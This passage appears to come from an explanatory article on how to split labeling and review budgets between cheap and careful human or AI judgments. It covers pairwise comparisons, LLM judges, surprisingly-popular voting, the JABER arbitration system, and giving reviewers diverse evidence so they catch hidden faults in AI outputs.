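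The studies probably disagree because they measure different things. Dorner and Hardt assume that each item has one correct answer and that any other label is a mistake. The two studies that favour many ratings also measure how much people disagree, for example over whether a comment is toxic. One rating can't show whether opinion on a comment is split 90 to 10 or 60 to 40.

For questions like toxicity, it can also help to have reviewers compare two comments instead of judging each one alone. People differ in how bad a comment has to be before they call it toxic, but this doesn't matter if they only say which of two is worse. In simulations in *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues, 2023), such comparisons usually gave more accurate results than majority votes on single items, and were less likely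 to magnify a bias the raters shared.

AI ratings can reduce the number of human ratings a comparison needs, even if the AI often disagrees with people. An AI judge that always scores two points higher than people do never matches their scores, but still ranks the outputs as they would. If the correlation between human and AI scores is 0.7, and the AI has scored a very large number of outputs, a company needs about half as many human scores to estimate the average. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) works out sample sizes for such studies and notes that there is no widely adopted way to decide how many items people should review.

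### Training on cheap and costly labels

The best division is different again when the labels will train a model. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) trained a language model to answer two-choice questions, first on less accurate labels priced at ten cents each and then on accurate ones priced at one dollar each. The prices were imaginary, and a smaller AI model produced the cheap labels.

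| Budget | Best accuracy | Best share of cheap labels |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

With a small budget, the company can't buy enough costly labels for the model to learn much, but cheap labels at least give it rough guidance. Once the model has learned most of what it can from cheap labels, the next dollar is better spent on costly, accurate ones. With a large budget, cheap labels add nothing. At $257, the best mixture was 90% cheap labels by number, but costly labels accounted for roughly half the spending.

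Mallen and Belrose also tried spending the costly labels on the questions where the half-trained model was least certain. With a $257 budget, accuracy was 79% instead of 77%, a difference within the margin of error, and there was no gain at higher budgets.

More capable models seem to need fewer careful labels. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% on a set of exam questions after training on ten accurate examples, so cheap labels would not have helped it at any budget in the experiment. Today's models are far stronger, which suggests that developers should move to a few careful labels sooner. However, the models could mostly answer these questions already, and training only had to bring out that knowledge.

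Label noise also matters. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, added errors to the labels of handwritten digits and found that the noisier the labels were, the more it helped to relabel the same images instead of labeling new ones. Dorner and Hardt's theorem is about testing finished systems, so the two results don't contradict each other. Neither result covers cases where most people make the same mistake.

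### When a minority knows better

Sometimes a few quick reviewers know the right answer but the rest outvote them. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a way to find the right answer in such cases using only the reviewers' responses. Each reviewer answers the question and also predicts how many others will give each answer. The method chooses the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that gets more votes than the reviewers predicted.

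Their example is the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" Most people say yes, because it is a large, famous city in that state. People who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, and they also know that most others will get it wrong.

Suppose 100 reviewers look at a piece of code with a subtle bug. Seventy approve it and expect, on average, that 90% of reviewers will approve. Thirty recognise the bug and expect that 75% will approve, because they know it is easy to miss. The average prediction is

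0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 75% = 85.5%

The average prediction was 85.5% approval, but only 70% approve. Objection is therefore more popular than predicted, at 30% instead of 14.5%, so the method rejects the code. If the average prediction had been 60% approval, the same 70 to 30 vote would have passed it.

To see why this works, suppose 60% of people would say yes to the Philadelphia question if the true answer were no, and 90% if it were yes. People know these two figures but not which case they are in, so they predict a yes vote between 60% and 90%. Because the true answer is no, only 60% vote yes, which is fewer than predicted, and the method picks "no". Asking people how confident they are isn't enough. Prelec and colleagues construct two questions with the same votes and confidence levels but opposite correct answers, so no rule based only on votes and confidence could get both right.

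On 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where most predictions were close to an even split and so rarely changed the verdict.

A majority vote can be less accurate than the average voter, as happened with the artworks. An average art professional had a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. Everyone knew that expensive works are rare, and a vote counts that shared knowledge once for each person. Reviewers who all know that most AI outputs are sound could miss the unsound ones in the same way.

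The method works only if enough people have the right information and realise that others lack it. Reviewers must also predict honestly. The panel has to be fairly large, and thirty reviewers at three minutes each would take 90 minutes, nearly as long as a deep review. The method may be most useful for questions that a deep review can't settle either, or for choosing among several answers, since *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) extends it to rankings.

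It can't recover information that nobody on the panel has, so it would still miss the 50 hidden faults in the budget example. Prelec and colleagues say that if the available evidence is misleading, the answer that best fits it may be wrong.

### Different evidence instead of more reviewers

When reviewers keep agreeing, either they are right or something is misleading all of them. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, work out when further checks can distinguish these cases. Suppose reviewers support a correct label 73% of the time and a wrong one 27% of the time, but a shared bias towards the wrong label raises the second figure to 73%. A long run of checks with 73% support then fits a wrong label with the bias as well as it fits a correct label without it.

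Suppose the company started with a 70% chance that the label was correct and a 20% chance that the bias was present. The starting probability is then 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 that the label is correct and the bias is absent, and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 that the label is wrong and the bias is present. After many checks, the chance that the label is correct settles at 0.56 / 0.62, or about 90%, and stays there even after ten thousand checks. A company that treated the checks as independent would become almost certain that the label was correct.

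In practice, extra judgements can add almost no information. On a difficult set of comparisons between AI responses, Yang and colleagues found that further AI judgements agreed with correct first choices 68.8% of the time and with wrong ones 68.5%. At those rates, ten supporting judgements would raise a 70% chance of being right to only about 71%.

The JABER system tracks both explanations and chooses the next step by expected cost: accept the label, ask for another opinion, get a new label or send the item to an arbitrator. In a test on 40 factual claims, eight of which started with a wrong label, AI models did all the reviewing. The ordinary reviewers shared a background note that could be wrong, while the arbitrator looked for its own evidence and never saw the note.

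One claim was about the publication date of *The Hobbit*, which is 21 September 1937. The note gave 22 September, and the reviewers who read it replaced a correct label with a wrong one. JABER estimated that the new label had a 76% chance of being right but sent it to the arbitrator, and the arbitrator restored the correct label.

JABER and a simpler rule both finished with no errors, but JABER cost 30% less. The simpler rule asked for a second label and went to the arbitrator whenever the two differed. With only 40 claims, a true error rate as high as 7% could still produce a perfect score. JABER also did worse than a simplified version of itself when Yang and colleagues reduced the penalties for wrong and unresolved labels. The arbitrator's separate evidence probably mattered more than the planning.

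In a calculation using Dietrich and List's model of shared evidence, giving reviewers different kinds of evidence can improve accuracy more than adding reviewers who all see the same evidence. Suppose what is on the screen is misleading for 10% of outputs, and each reviewer reads it correctly 80% of the time. Nine reviewers who see the same screen reach the right verdict 88% of the time, and an unlimited number would reach 90%. Now suppose the nine are split into three groups of three, with one group seeing the output, another the documents it was based on, and the third the results of a test. If each kind of evidence is misleading for a different, unrelated 10% of outputs, and each group casts one vote, the verdict is right 91% of the time.

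This works only if the kinds of evidence can fail separately. If the AI system wrote the documents and ran the test itself, the same mistake might appear in all three. Using different reviewers can help for a similar reason. Li and colleagues improved a panel of AI judges by replacing some of the strongest with weaker ones that made different mistakes.

New evidence can also make a hidden fault visible to shallow reviewers. A deep review takes as long as 40 shallow checks and has a 70% chance of finding a hidden fault. If a test result on the screen gave a shallow reviewer a 1.75% chance of noticing a hidden fault, the 40 checks would find as many hidden faults as the deep review. With a 10% chance, checking every output once would take 50 hours and find five of the 50 hidden faults, while 25 deep reviews would find about one in the same time. Some of the hours set aside for deep reviews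 may therefore be better spent on finding out what evidence would help shallow reviewers notice hidden faults.
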